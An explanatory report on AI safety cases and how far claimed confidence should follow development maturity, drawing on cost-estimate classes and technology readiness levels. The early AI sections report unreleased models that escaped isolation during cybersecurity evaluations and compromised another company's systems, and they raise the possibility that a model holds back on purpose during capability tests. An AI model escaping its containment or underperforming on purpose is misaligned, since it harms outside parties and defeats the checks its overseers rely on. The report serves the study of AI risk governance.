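# Matching the confidence claimed in AI safety cases to the maturity of a system's development

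## What does it mean to claim confidence that an AI system is safe?

Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) make much the same decision several times for each model, when they choose whether to continue training it, whether to let their own staff use it, and whether to release it to the public. They have different evidence each time. Before training starts, they have forecasts based on earlier models. During training, they have test results from an unfinished system. They get a record of how the model behaves in ordinary use only after people have started using it, when most of these decisions have already been made.

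A safety case is one way to set out the reasons for such a decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it, in essence, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The United Kingdom formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Engineers now also write them for aircraft, cars and hospitals, and AI developers want to adopt the practice. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that no frontier run of reinforcement learning (the part of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does) should continue without structured safety documentation. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

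In some other fields, what people may claim about a project depends on how far it has progressed. Cost engineers, for example, grade their estimates in five classes and expect the early ones to be off by a wide margin. Whether AI safety cases need similar staged classes is a question about confidence, a word people use for several different things.

### A small safety case

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone can use with a free online account. The top-level claim, which the rest of the case must support, is that the model does not pose unacceptable risk in that setting. They count a risk as unacceptable if the model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

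The claim rests on the argument that the model could not do serious harm even if it tried, because its capabilities fall below red lines that the developer set with expert advice. The evidence consists of test results, a report from outsiders who attacked the system, and a forecast of how much better tools might improve the model's abilities after release. The safety case allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and surrounding software, and the developer must write a new safety case once the model exceeds that allowance.

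Test scores alone would be evidence without an argument. A safety case also has to explain why a model that fails tests of dangerous capabilities would be unable to do harm outside them. Critics can challenge that explanation with specific doubts, which safety engineers call defeaters. For example, the testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do, or the model may have held back on purpose. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, raises both possibilities as open technical problems.

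### The bound and the confidence

The figure of 1 in 10 million is a claim bound, a number inside the claim. Confidence is separate from this bound. It is the degree of belief, given the argument and the evidence, that the claim is true. The two are easy to confuse because both can be expressed as probabilities.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a weather forecaster to distinguish a claim from the confidence in it. Suppose the forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow, and past records show that such predictions are wrong one time in twenty. The forecast is sun, and the confidence in it is 95%. That 95% describes the forecaster's method and record, and is not part of the forecast. The distinction also applies when the forecast itself contains a probability. "A 10% chance of rain" might come from a good atmospheric model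 or from a glance out of the window, and the 10% would look the same in both cases.

Weather forecasters can check their forecasts against a long record of past days. AI developers have no comparable record for catastrophic harm, because there are few models, each differs from the last, and the most important events are too harmful to let happen repeatedly. Confidence in an AI safety case therefore depends much more on judgement about the argument than confidence in a weather forecast does.

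Barrett and colleagues write the overall belief that a deployed system will be safe as

$$P_{dss} = f(P_c, P_{conf})$$

where P_c is the probability of safety that the claim itself states and P_conf is the confidence in the argument for it. They do not commit to a form for f here, but the notation brings out a trade. A developer can claim that its system poses no cyber risk at all, which in effect sets P_c to 1, and accept that confidence in so strong a claim will be low. Or it can claim only that the chance of damage above so many billion dollars, or so many lives, stays under some percentage. Confidence in this weaker claim can be higher, on exactly the same evidence. So a confidence figure means little until one knows which claim it belongs to. "80% confident" is a modest thing to say about a loose bound and a bold one to say about 1 in 10 million.

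Barrett and colleagues argue that the more critical a system is, the more confidence in its safety is needed. For cars and aircraft, standards set how much assurance work a given level of risk requires (ISO 26262 for vehicle electronics, DO-178C for aircraft software). Frontier AI had no such standard when Barrett and colleagues wrote, so each developer had to decide for itself. Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute list wording the top-level claim and quantifying confidence among the things the field does not yet know how to do.

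### Development phases, and harm before release

A model can be in one of five development phases: planned, in training, in use by the developer's own staff and systems (internal deployment), released to some users, or in wide use. Each phase brings its own decision and makes a new kind of evidence possible. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) uses only three phases, which are research, internal deployment and external deployment.

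| Development phase | Decision ahead | Evidence that first becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Start training? | Forecasts from earlier or smaller models |
| In training | Continue? Let staff use it? | Tests on unfinished versions; monitoring of training |
| Used inside the company | Release it to anyone outside? | Logs of real work by staff |
| Released to some users | Widen access? | Experience of a limited group of outside users |
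| In wide use | Keep, restrict or withdraw it? | Incident reports; investigations of misuse at scale |

Unlike a car that never leaves the factory, an AI system can cause harm before public deployment, so the rows above the last two also carry risk. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, explains why in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). A thief can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and run the model without the developer's safeguards. Employees can misuse it. The model may also pursue unintended goals during internal use or even training. A test just before release comes too late to prevent harm from earlier internal use, and it does little to prevent theft. METR adds that training is harder to undo than release, because a company can quickly take a model off the market, but somebody can steal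 the weights for as long as the company holds them.

In July 2026, eighteen months after METR published this, unreleased OpenAI models provided an example. During internal cybersecurity evaluations, they got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised another company's systems, as OpenAI recounts in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

OpenAI has since explained why it keeps the research phase under strict control. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November document, models in this phase have not finished their safety training or review. Researchers sometimes run them in far larger configurations than they would for a public release, such as 10,000 agents working at once on one mathematical problem, and training generates large numbers of actions that no one reviews individually. Internal deployment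 adds a different risk, because the model can then reach the internet, staff messages and the company's source code. OpenAI requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before a model moves from one phase to the next.

This would be familiar to a safety engineer. Feakins and colleagues describe the safety case as a document that engineers start during design and maintain until the system is retired, and they criticize the AI literature for focusing mainly on the decision to deploy. Practice has been moving toward this approach, at least in written policies and guidance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies typically schedule tests during training as well as before and after deployment, and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) urges developers to do risk work before the final training run to reduce the burden.

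Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting a safety case into separate pieces for separate steps, such as pretraining, because the steps depend on one another. This objection is fair, so it makes more sense to treat a staged class as the grade that a single, growing safety case holds at a given date than as a label for one of several unconnected documents.

### Three scales that are easy to confuse

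A system's development phase measures how mature it is. People often confuse this scale with two others, how bad the harm could be and how good the evidence is.

Severity is how much harm the system could cause if its safeguards failed. Developers' capability thresholds measure something similar. The top category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published rules for its most capable models, is called Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing it at every stage. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that discussion of AI safety tends to come before any actual harm, so severity ratings like this are mostly inferred rather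 than based on observed outcomes.

Evidence maturity, or the strength of the evidence behind a claim, is how complete, tested, independent and relevant to real use that evidence is. For example, results from hacking exercises are mature if the exercises cover the attacks that matter, if someone has tried hard to overturn the results, if someone outside the company has repeated them, and if the exercises resemble real attacks. Relevance to real use is a common weak point. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports on an inability argument from Google DeepMind that used stand-in tasks to show what a model could not do. The results only weakly confirmed the claims that mattered for deployment, which were that the model lacked a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human.

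The same paper works through an example safety case, called RobotCorp, and describes it as too immature to yield any confidence information. Nobody had yet gathered the evidence for some branches of the argument, so the case produced no confidence figure rather than a low one.

The three scales can move separately, as they publicly did in 2026. In August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold. By 1 September, after further evaluations, the company had concluded that it did. The evidence had changed, but the severity category under discussion had not.

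*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an episode from July in which OpenAI had let some staff use a model trained for long tasks. They ran into new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, and the company paused access and built new evaluations. The system had advanced a phase, but the evidence about it turned out to be weaker than its stage of development suggested. Wide use alone does not solve this problem. A developer learns a good deal about ordinary failures from a year of ordinary conversations, but may learn almost nothing about a rare catastrophe.

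### A ceiling, or a wider range

The question is whether a rule should govern how much confidence a developer may claim in a model's safety case, given the model's development phase and the maturity of the evidence about it. People who say yes can mean two rather different things.

Reviewers may want a confidence ceiling, which is the highest confidence, or the tightest bound on risk, that a developer may claim from a given kind of evidence. For example, a developer might test a half-trained model for a week and want to claim, with 99% confidence, that the chance of severe harm is below 1 in 10,000 a year. A ceiling might limit claims from a week of such tests to 80% confidence in a bound of 1 in 100. (All these figures are invented.) A reviewer would then send the safety case back, even if the developer thought it had good reasons for its claim. The ceiling has to restrict confidence and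 the bound together, because the same evidence can support a tighter bound at lower confidence. If it restricted only confidence, the developer could stay at 80% and claim a risk of zero.

Or they may want to require developers to report uncertainty, expecting the range to be wide early on. This rule allows any estimate. The same developer could keep 1 in 10,000 as its best guess, but would have to add that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. After months of monitored internal use, it could narrow the range if the new evidence supported that.

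The choice between a ceiling on confidence and a reported range matters to whoever has to act on the safety case. A ceiling protects a board or a regulator from figures that the evidence doesn't support. It would also block some well-founded early claims, since a developer can sometimes establish quickly that a small model is very bad at a given kind of attack. A range lets the developer report that knowledge, but it depends on the developer's willingness to admit ignorance, and a hurried reader can still pick out the more reassuring end. Where the evidence doesn't support any figure yet, as with RobotCorp, there is no figure for a ceiling to limit and a range would be made up, so the developer should write "unknown".

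Under either rule, a developer that may claim only low confidence must still meet the level a decision requires before proceeding. People used to cost estimates can easily miss this, because a rough cost figure is often good enough to justify the next round of planning. For safety cases, Buhl, Sett and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until someone has argued convincingly that it is not. If a decision calls for 95% confidence and the evidence allows a claim of 80%, the developer has to wait, gather more evidence, or attempt something less risky.

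OpenAI's treatment of Astra followed this logic. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August 2026 that the model *may* have Critical cyber capability, and that possibility was enough for it to impose its strictest security requirements. Partly in response to July's break-in, it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller runs and tests produced more evidence of alignment, meaning that the models behaved as intended and stayed responsive to human oversight. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the slowdown as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer holding back a model specifically over cyber concerns.

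At the end of November, OpenAI generalized the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, stating that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold. Downes (2026), who quotes this principle in a commentary with the same title, reads it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh for a company that had just delayed its own largest training run, but Downes has a point about the wording, because "sufficient" doesn't constrain anyone until someone has decided in advance how strong the demonstration must be.

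## How do cost-estimate classes tie stated accuracy to project maturity?

Cost engineers, who estimate what projects such as refineries and office blocks will cost, have an established way to decide in advance how good an estimate must be before anyone spends serious money based on it. Their professional body, AACE International, sorts estimates into five classes. Class 5 is for a project that is little more than an idea, and Class 1 is for one whose design is nearly or fully complete.

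Companies use the classes together with stage gates, the points at the end of each project phase when management decides whether to pay for the next. AACE International's *Guide to Cost Estimate Classification Systems* (2022) explains that the money released at each gate depends on how well the decision makers understand the risk and how much of it they will accept. Nobody understands a Class 5 project well, so a Class 5 estimate justifies only the small sum needed to define the project better.

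### The five classes

*Cost Estimate Classification System* (Christensen and Dysert, 2011), an AACE recommended practice, gives the following figures for the process industries, which include chemical plants and refineries.

| Estimate class | Project definition complete | Typical use | Low end of range | High end of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 5 | 0–2% | Screening concepts | −20% to −50% | +30% to +100% |
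| Class 4 | 1–15% | Studying feasibility | −15% to −30% | +20% to +50% |
| Class 3 | 10–40% | Authorizing or controlling a budget | −10% to −20% | +10% to +30% |
| Class 2 | 30–75% | Controlling costs; bidding | −5% to −15% | +5% to +20% |
| Class 1 | 65–100% | Checking another estimate; bidding | −3% to −10% | +3% to +15% |

"Project definition" means the drawings, lists and specifications that determine what gets built. AACE calls these documents deliverables, and each class has a key one. Class 5 requires a block flow diagram, which sketches the main steps in the process, and the main parties must have agreed on it. Class 4 requires process flow diagrams that are ready for designers to use. Class 3 requires equally ready piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show individual pipes and gauges. For Class 2, the engineers must have finished all the specifications and data sheets.

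Estimators change their methods as a project matures. For a Class 5 estimate, they may know only the plant's type, location and capacity, so they scale the cost from earlier plants, which can take less than an hour. A Class 2 estimate often has tens of thousands of separately priced items.

### What the percentages mean

Each end of the range has two figures because the range varies from project to project. For a Class 5 estimate, it might be −20% to +30% for a familiar kind of plant with good cost records from earlier ones, and −50% to +100% for a complex plant with unfamiliar technology.

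The percentages apply to an estimate that already includes contingency, which is money for costs that the team expects but cannot yet itemize. Estimators typically set the contingency so that the project has an even chance of costing less than the total. The actual cost should fall between the low and high ends of the range around that total about 80% of the time. John Hollmann, a cost engineer and the main contributor to AACE's guide, labels the two ends the 10th and 90th percentiles in *Improve Your Contingency Estimates for More Realistic Project Budgets*. About one project in ten should therefore cost more than the high end.

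If a team prices a plant at $85 million and adds $15 million of contingency, the accuracy percentages apply to the resulting $100 million estimate.

| Estimate of $100 million | Narrowest typical range | Widest typical range |
|---|---|---|
| At Class 5 | $80 million to $130 million | $50 million to $200 million |
| At Class 3 | $90 million to $110 million | $80 million to $130 million |

The widest accuracy range for Class 3 is the same as the narrowest for Class 5, so someone who knows only the classes of two estimates can't be sure which is more accurate. Christensen and Dysert describe how a Class 5 estimate for a repeat of an earlier plant can turn out as accurate as a Class 3 estimate for a plant with new technology.

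All of these ranges apply only to a fixed scope. If the owner decides halfway through to double the plant's capacity, the range is not meant to cover the extra cost.

In safety-case terms, the high end of a cost range is a claim bound, and the estimator is about 90% confident that the cost will stay below it. AACE's convention keeps that confidence level fixed and loosens the bound when the project is immature. It therefore requires estimators to report a wide enough range, but it sets no ceiling on confidence, so an estimator with good grounds for a narrow range at Class 5 may state one.

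### From four names to five numbers

AACE's first guideline, in 1958, proposed four types of estimate called Order of Magnitude, Preliminary, Definitive and Detailed. It described each by purpose, accuracy, the information behind it and the method of estimating. Accuracy improved as the team defined the project more fully, a principle that still holds.

During the 1990s stage gates became standard in the process industries, and most companies' systems had five phases. In 1997 AACE replaced the four types with five numbered classes to match. It dropped names such as "definitive" because they suggested a use, an accuracy or a method that a particular estimate might not have. It also replaced fixed ranges, which gave every estimate of a type the same plus-or-minus figure, with the ranges of ranges in the table above, because a copy of an existing plant and a plant with a new process can be equally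 well defined and still differ greatly in how predictable their costs are.

The system is widely used. ASTM International's *Standard Classification for Cost Estimate Classification System* (2024) applies it to any industry, and Western Power, an Australian electricity utility, publishes nearly the same ranges and presents them as 80% confidence intervals. Fixed ranges persist even in guidance that rejects them. Alberta Infrastructure, the Canadian province's infrastructure department, tells project teams in *Classes of Construction Cost Estimates* (July 2025) that the accuracy range must come from a risk analysis of the specific project, never from a figure set beforehand. Yet the same document describes each class with a single range, such as −30% to +50% for Class 5, which is the outermost pair of figures from the standard.

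Those Alberta figures are narrower than the ones for chemical plants because they are for buildings. *Cost Estimate Classification System* (Bredehoeft, 2012), a companion to Christensen and Dysert's practice, uses almost the same percentages of project definition for buildings but puts the high end of Class 5 at +30% to +50%, whereas a chemical plant might reach +100%. It covers only repeatable projects and leaves out concert halls, stadiums and research buildings. Christensen and Dysert's practice excludes research and development work and software.

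So the percentages are specific to each industry and its track record. According to AACE International, extensive research supports the ranges for some industries, especially the process industries. For less-studied industries, the required documents and the ranges rest more on consensus among the people who reviewed the practice. A similar table for AI safety would, at best, rest on that kind of consensus.

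### What fixes the class

Only the maturity of the deliverables decides the class. The estimate's purpose, its method, the effort that went into it and its accuracy are secondary. Even the percentage of definition complete is a rough guide, and Christensen and Dysert tell estimators not to use it to assign the class. If a company has spent a third of its engineering budget but has not produced usable piping and instrumentation diagrams, it does not yet have a Class 3 estimate. In safety-case terms, the AACE classes are closer to evidence maturity than to development phase, because time and money spent count only if they have produced the documents.

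An estimate reaches Class 3 only when all the key deliverables meet the standard for Class 3, and there are no intermediate classes such as Class 3.5. If a few less important documents lag behind, the team may call the estimate "Class 3 with exceptions", provided that it lists those documents. One weak part can also hold back a whole project. In an example from AACE International, the estimate for a process plant is Class 3, but the estimate for its supply of steam and power is only Class 4. Approving the plant alone may be a mistake, because later changes to the utilities could force major changes to the plant.

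The rule people most often break is that an estimate's class does not determine its accuracy. Accuracy has to come from a quantitative risk analysis of how far the particular project's uncertainties could move its cost. Unfamiliar technology, complexity, poor cost records, an inexperienced estimator or a rushed job can all widen the range without changing the class. AACE International adds that for complex projects, or for companies that manage projects badly, the high end can be more than twice the figure in the table. A Class 3 estimate of $100 million could therefore have a high end above $160 million.

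The class also does not guarantee good work. A contract for "a Class 3 estimate" specifies which documents the estimator must use, but not how carefully to use them.

The link between class and decision is even looser. A reasonably prudent owner can normally commit the full budget at Class 3. But oil companies sometimes commit at Class 4 because they have to sign development agreements early, and governments building infrastructure often wait for tenders and Class 2. The evidence behind a given class is the same in each case, but the decision makers differ in how much uncertainty they can accept.

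Some estimates fall outside the five classes. Owners may need to estimate what it will cost to dismantle a nuclear plant decades from now, when both the job and the technology will almost certainly have changed. AACE International treats such an estimate as Class 5 if the owner regularly updates it through a controlled process, and the accuracy ranges then apply to the job as currently imagined. If no one plans to keep the estimate up to date, it is "Unclassified", or "Class 10" where company procedures require a number, and it has no accuracy range. The number skips from 5 to 10 so that people don't read it as one more step on the scale. The estimator must still document the basis of the figure.

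Class 10 is a recognized category that lets cost engineers give an estimate without stating its accuracy. A similar category would suit an unfinished safety case like RobotCorp's.

### Whether actual costs stay within the ranges

The best early test came from RAND, an American research institute. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, collected confidential data from 34 companies on 44 plants in the United States and Canada, many of them the first of their kind. They had 106 usable estimates for 40 of the plants, made at different points in each project, and compared each estimate with the plant's final cost. To isolate the error in the estimates, they first adjusted for inflation and for changes in what the owner wanted, and removed the reported cost of strikes, bad weather and new regulations.

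RAND numbered its estimates from 0 for the earliest to 4 for the latest, the reverse of AACE's order. Every figure in this table is a percentage of the final cost, so a perfect estimate would be 100%. The expected ranges are those that companies conventionally assumed at the time.

| RAND estimate | Number of estimates | Expected range | Actual average | Average plus or minus one standard deviation |
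|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (earliest) | 7 | 60–140% | 49% | 27–72% |
| 1 | 18 | 70–130% | 62% | 40–85% |
| 2 | 30 | 80–120% | 78% | 63–92% |
| 3 | 27 | 90–110% | 83% | 71–95% |
| 4 (latest) | 24 | 95–105% | 93% | 85–101% |

The estimates became more accurate and their spread narrowed as the projects matured, as a system of classes requires. But in every row, the *average* estimate was below the range expected to contain almost all estimates. Nearly all the estimates were too low, although planners had assumed that errors would fall evenly on both sides. The earliest estimates were about half of the final cost.

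A wider range would have helped only partly. If an estimate is systematically too low, a wide symmetrical range around it still leaves the actual cost near the edge. AACE's later ranges extend further above the estimate than below it, up to +100% at Class 5. But in RAND's small group of earliest estimates, the average plant cost about twice its estimate, which is at the very top of even that range.

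The old ranges were also unclear about what share of projects should fall within them. Merrow and colleagues found that some writers on estimating expected every project to fall within the range, while others expected 95%, 90% or 80%. Most of the ranges seemed to be rules of thumb about what accuracy ought to be. AACE's 80% convention is an improvement because people can check it against a set of finished projects.

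Many companies blamed inflation, regulators or bad luck. All the external causes together, including changes of scope, explained only about a quarter of the average shortfall. To explain the rest, Merrow and colleagues fitted an equation for the ratio *R* of estimated to actual cost. With rounded coefficients it is

$$R = 1.122 - 0.0030N - 0.021I - 0.011C + 0.0011E - kU$$

where

- *N* is the percentage of the estimated cost that goes on technology with no previous commercial use;
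- *I* is how much trouble impurities caused during development, from 0 to 5;
- *C* is the number of linked steps in the process;
- *E* is the percentage of three minor cost items, such as land, that the estimate includes, which is probably a sign of how detailed it is;
- *U* is how undefined the project is, from 2 (fully defined) to 8 (no site information and little or no engineering);
- *k* is 0.040 if engineers have proven the process at or near commercial scale, and 0.064 if it is still in research and development.

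Two equally well-defined projects would probably be put in the same class, even if their final costs are likely to differ widely from the same estimate. In an invented example, two plants each have six steps and one of the three minor items in their estimates, and both are rather poorly defined, with *U* at 6. The first uses only proven technology and had no trouble with impurities. Its *R* is about 0.85, so an estimate of $100 million implies a final cost of about $118 million. The second has half its cost in unproven technology, scores 3 for impurities and is still in research and development. Its *R* is about 0.50, so the same estimate implies a final cost of about $200 million.

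The equation explains 83% of the variation in *R* and comes within ten percentage points for 88 of the 106 estimates. Merrow and colleagues fitted and tested it on the same data, so it would do less well on new plants, and they warn against treating the coefficients as exact. The sample also leaned toward innovative plants, so the averages are a poor guide to routine ones. Still, the companies could have foreseen much of the error, because they could judge everything in the equation well before they had spent most of the money.

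The pattern extends beyond chemical plants. Merrow, Chapel and Worthing had already found in *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (1979) that estimating errors in every type of system they examined depended on how well defined the system was, how much it changed and how new the technology was.

Hollmann's later figures, which draw on several researchers' work, suggest that the problem persisted after the classes were reformed. The average large project in the chemical process industries overran its approved budget by 21%, even after contingency, and one in ten overran by more than 70%. A budget set at even odds should be overrun half the time, so the evidence of bias is the size of the typical overrun. Companies usually allowed 5–10% for contingency. On a $100 million base, an 8% allowance makes a budget of $108 million, and a 21% overrun raises the cost to about $131 million.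 The contingency needed for even odds was therefore about 31%, at least three times what companies usually set aside.

The predicted range was also too narrow. Actual costs ran from about 10% under budget to 70% over, excluding major changes of scope and price escalation. Owners had typically approved these projects at slightly better than Class 4, and the widest range in AACE's table for Class 4 has an upper limit of +50%.

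Hollmann found the reverse for small projects run by individual plants, which tend to finish slightly under budget. The engineers in charge don't want to spend weeks asking for more money, so they pad their estimates. Companies with the most predictable costs often achieve this by overfunding projects and spending the surplus, which can make those projects 5–20% more expensive than they would be under a more disciplined but less predictable system. A record of staying within a range is therefore weak evidence that the estimates were good.

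A formal risk analysis can also fail to reflect a project's risks. In one popular method, a team assigns a low and a high figure to each line of the estimate, and a computer combines them in thousands of random trials. Hollmann cites research by IPA, a consultancy that Merrow founded, which found that this method yields a contingency of about 9%, give or take four percentage points, whatever the project's actual risks. The team describes its uncertainty about prices but never links the larger risks to the cost, so the trials leave those risks out. Requiring accuracy to come from risk analysis therefore helps only if the analysis can show more uncertainty than the team would like.

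Hollmann's recommended contingency figures also allow for some overrating of project maturity. For Class 3, Hollmann assumes that the team has rated its project too generously, because few projects fully reach Class 3 and most are funded closer to Class 4. Such overrating is unsurprising, because the project's own estimator normally assigns the class. If the estimate comes in too high, the people doing the rating may lose the project and, in a slow economy, their jobs.

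Pressure from management makes this worse. In some of RAND's cases, management had rejected an estimate as too high. The estimators then cut the contingency and chose more optimistic assumptions, and the new figures were less accurate than the old ones, which were usually too low already. Merrow and colleagues left these cases out of their analysis, so their table, if anything, understates the industry's errors. Three decades later, Hollmann (2012), in *Estimate Accuracy*, complained that many cost engineers still went along with management's biases by using unreliable methods, and compared those who used sound methods to Cassandra.

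RAND saw no trend of improvement in estimates over the roughly twelve years its data covered, even though every finished plant has a final cost to learn from. Some companies had not kept their old estimates in any usable form, and others had the data but never analysed it. Managers tended to blame each overrun on special circumstances that would not recur.

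## What do technology readiness levels measure, and what do they leave out?

Cost engineers grade a project by its documents, but engineers who build spacecraft and weapons also grade individual technologies by the testing they have undergone, using technology readiness levels from 1 to 9. NASA researcher Stan Sadin devised the first version, which had seven levels, in 1974, and NASA adopted the present nine in the 1990s. Shipping, oil and electronics companies now use the scale too.

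A technology readiness level (TRL) measures how close the tested item was to the finished product and how close the test conditions were to real use. The table condenses the definitions in the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

| Level | What the developers must show | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Research on a basic principle, then analysis of a possible use | On paper |
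| 3 | Separate critical parts that behave as predicted | Laboratory |
| 4 | Basic components working together in a rough assembly | Laboratory |
| 5 | A more faithful assembly, working with realistic supporting parts | Relevant environment |
| 6 | A prototype near the final size, weight and performance | Relevant environment |
| 7 | A full prototype | Operational environment |
| 8 | The finished system passing its tests | The full range of expected conditions |
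| 9 | The finished system doing its job | Real missions |

A relevant environment simulates the most important and most stressful features of real use. An operational environment is the setting where the system will be used, or one very close to it, such as a test flight for an aircraft radar. At levels 5 and 6, developers must explain how the test conditions differed from those the system will face in use.

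### One technology's climb

The Airborne Laser was a US Missile Defense Agency weapon, carried in a converted Boeing 747 and designed to burst the fuel tanks of enemy missiles soon after launch. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) reports that engineers first fired all six modules of the laser together in November 2004, but too briefly to predict its power. In December 2005 they held the beam for more than ten seconds at about 83% of the intended power, which program officials thought was enough for 95% of the intended range. Meanwhile, other engineers flew the equipment for aiming and steadying the beam. By early 2006 the program office rated one of the weapon's seven critical technologies as fully mature (level 7) and the other six, including the laser, as nearly mature (level 6).

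The next step was to shoot down a missile from the aircraft. Trouble joining the laser to its aiming equipment had already delayed that test to late 2008, and the aircraft did not destroy a test missile until February 2010. The Pentagon cancelled the program the following year. Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, had argued that the laser was far too weak to use from a safe distance. The weapon never came near level 9 even though it worked in flight, because a successful demonstration doesn't establish that a system is worth having.

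### Where the scale controls money

Building a full product costs far more than testing its parts, so agencies put their main gate just before full development. For major weapon programs, this gate is called Milestone B. In 2020, federal law required a senior official to certify, after an independent review, that a program's technology had worked in a relevant environment (level 6) before the program could pass. NASA typically asks for the same level before a technology joins a flight system.

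GAO recommends level 7 as the threshold for calling a technology mature, but it accepts level 6 for satellites because testing in space is impractical. The exception is sensible, but it rests on convenience. A satellite part at level 6 has no better evidence behind it than an aircraft part at the same level, yet GAO calls only the satellite part mature. Anyone who grades evidence about AI catastrophes will be tempted to lower the required level in the same way, because nobody can test a safeguard in a real catastrophe.

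Assessors first pick out a program's critical technologies, meaning those that the system depends on and that are new or used in a new way. A team from outside the program then rates only these. If the team rates several as a group, the group takes the lowest rating among them. The team can also decline to give a rating if the tests were inconclusive, much as cost engineers can leave an estimate unclassified.

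According to GAO, a program whose technology falls short can switch to a mature alternative, ask the users to relax their requirements, or keep working on the technology. The Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft entered development with four immature technologies, but its managers had a mature substitute ready for each.

The gate does not stop every program with immature technologies. Since 2018 the Pentagon has run a fast track for prototypes and new equipment, intended to take no more than five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of 40 programs had entered it with immature technologies, some as low as level 3 or 4, and that policy did not clearly forbid this. Eleven programs had started without identifying any critical technologies. One of them, the Army's XM30 combat vehicle, took seven years to identify them, and several then proved immature. The Pentagon has accepted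 GAO's recommendation to require that programs either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately.

Those eleven programs are more worrying for anyone who wants to copy the scale, because an assessor can only rate what is on the list. A safety case would have the same gap if the developer had never written down a kind of harm, since the omission would not lower any grade.

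### Do mature technologies lead to better programs?

GAO has for years compared weapon programs by how mature their technology was at the start, and it reports a large gap in cost growth. The figures below come from its 2006 report, which covered 52 programs, and from GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), which covered 62. They show the growth in research, development and testing costs since each program's first full estimate, averaged with weights for program cost.

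| Critical technologies when development began | Cost growth, 2006 report | Cost growth, 2007 report |
|---|---|---|
| All at level 7 or higher (GAO's standard) | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| All at level 6 or higher (the Pentagon's standard) | 18.8% | 8.4% |
| Some below level 7 | 34.9% | 32.3% |

Because the middle row includes the programs in the top row, the programs that met only the Pentagon's standard must have done worse than 18.8% in the first year and 8.4% in the second. One level on the scale seems to matter a good deal. Schedules show a similar gap. In the 2007 report, programs that began with mature technologies ran less than a month late on average, and the others ran more than 20 months late.

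The direction of these results is probably right, but their exact sizes deserve little trust. Only 10% of programs in the first report and 16% in the second met GAO's standard, or about five programs in the first and at most ten in the second. The middle figure more than halved in a year even though the two reports cover many of the same programs, so a few programs may account for the change.

The gaps in the 2007 report also depend on how programs are weighted. A simple average, which counts every program equally, widens the gap in development costs to 7% against 56%. It narrows the gap in the cost of each finished unit, from under 1% against 30% in the weighted figures to 21% against 31%.

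The ratings are not very reliable. GAO mostly took them from the program offices without checking, and it could not always reconstruct how mature a technology had been many years earlier. An official who knows that a program went badly may well remember its technology as less mature than it was.

A deeper difficulty is that programs with mature technologies differ from the rest in ways besides maturity. GAO's guide reprints an older comparison of four products. The Comanche helicopter began with technologies at levels 3 to 5, and its cost grew by 101%. The cost of an anti-armor munition that began at levels 2 and 3 grew by 88%. A Hughes satellite and a Jaguar car, with technologies at levels 6 and 8, had no cost growth. But the satellite and the car were commercial products, while the helicopter and the munition were military ones, and GAO notes that the Army also kept changing Comanche's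 scope, funding and pace.

Managers who are careful about one thing also tend to be careful about others. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2019) linked three practices to significantly lower growth in cost and schedule among 17 major programs: showing that critical technologies work in a relevant environment, holding an early design review, and finishing 90% of the drawings before a later review. In a separate GAO comparison, unit costs fell by 13.1% in programs that held the early review before starting development and rose by 33.6% in those that did not. Since a design review is associated with such a large gap, it is hard to say how much of the benefit comes from mature technology and how much from good management in general.

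RAND's study of chemical plants makes a causal link more plausible, because the share of unproven technology also predicted the size of cost overruns there. But all of this evidence concerns money and time, and none of it shows that a higher readiness level makes a system less likely to hurt anyone.

### What the number leaves out

For *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*, Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2015) interviewed staff at seven organizations that used the scale. They identified 15 problems, which they grouped under system complexity, planning and review, and the validity of the ratings. Interviews can't establish how common each problem is, but GAO, which wants agencies to use the scale more, acknowledges many of the same problems in its own guide.

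For a safety case, the most important omission is the probability of failure. GAO expects assessors to check that developers repeated a test often enough for the result to be statistically significant, but the resulting level is a single digit and gives no failure rate. A readiness assessment identifies gaps in the evidence but, as GAO states explicitly, does not assign a level of risk to a project. Someone else has to work out what those gaps mean for the risk.

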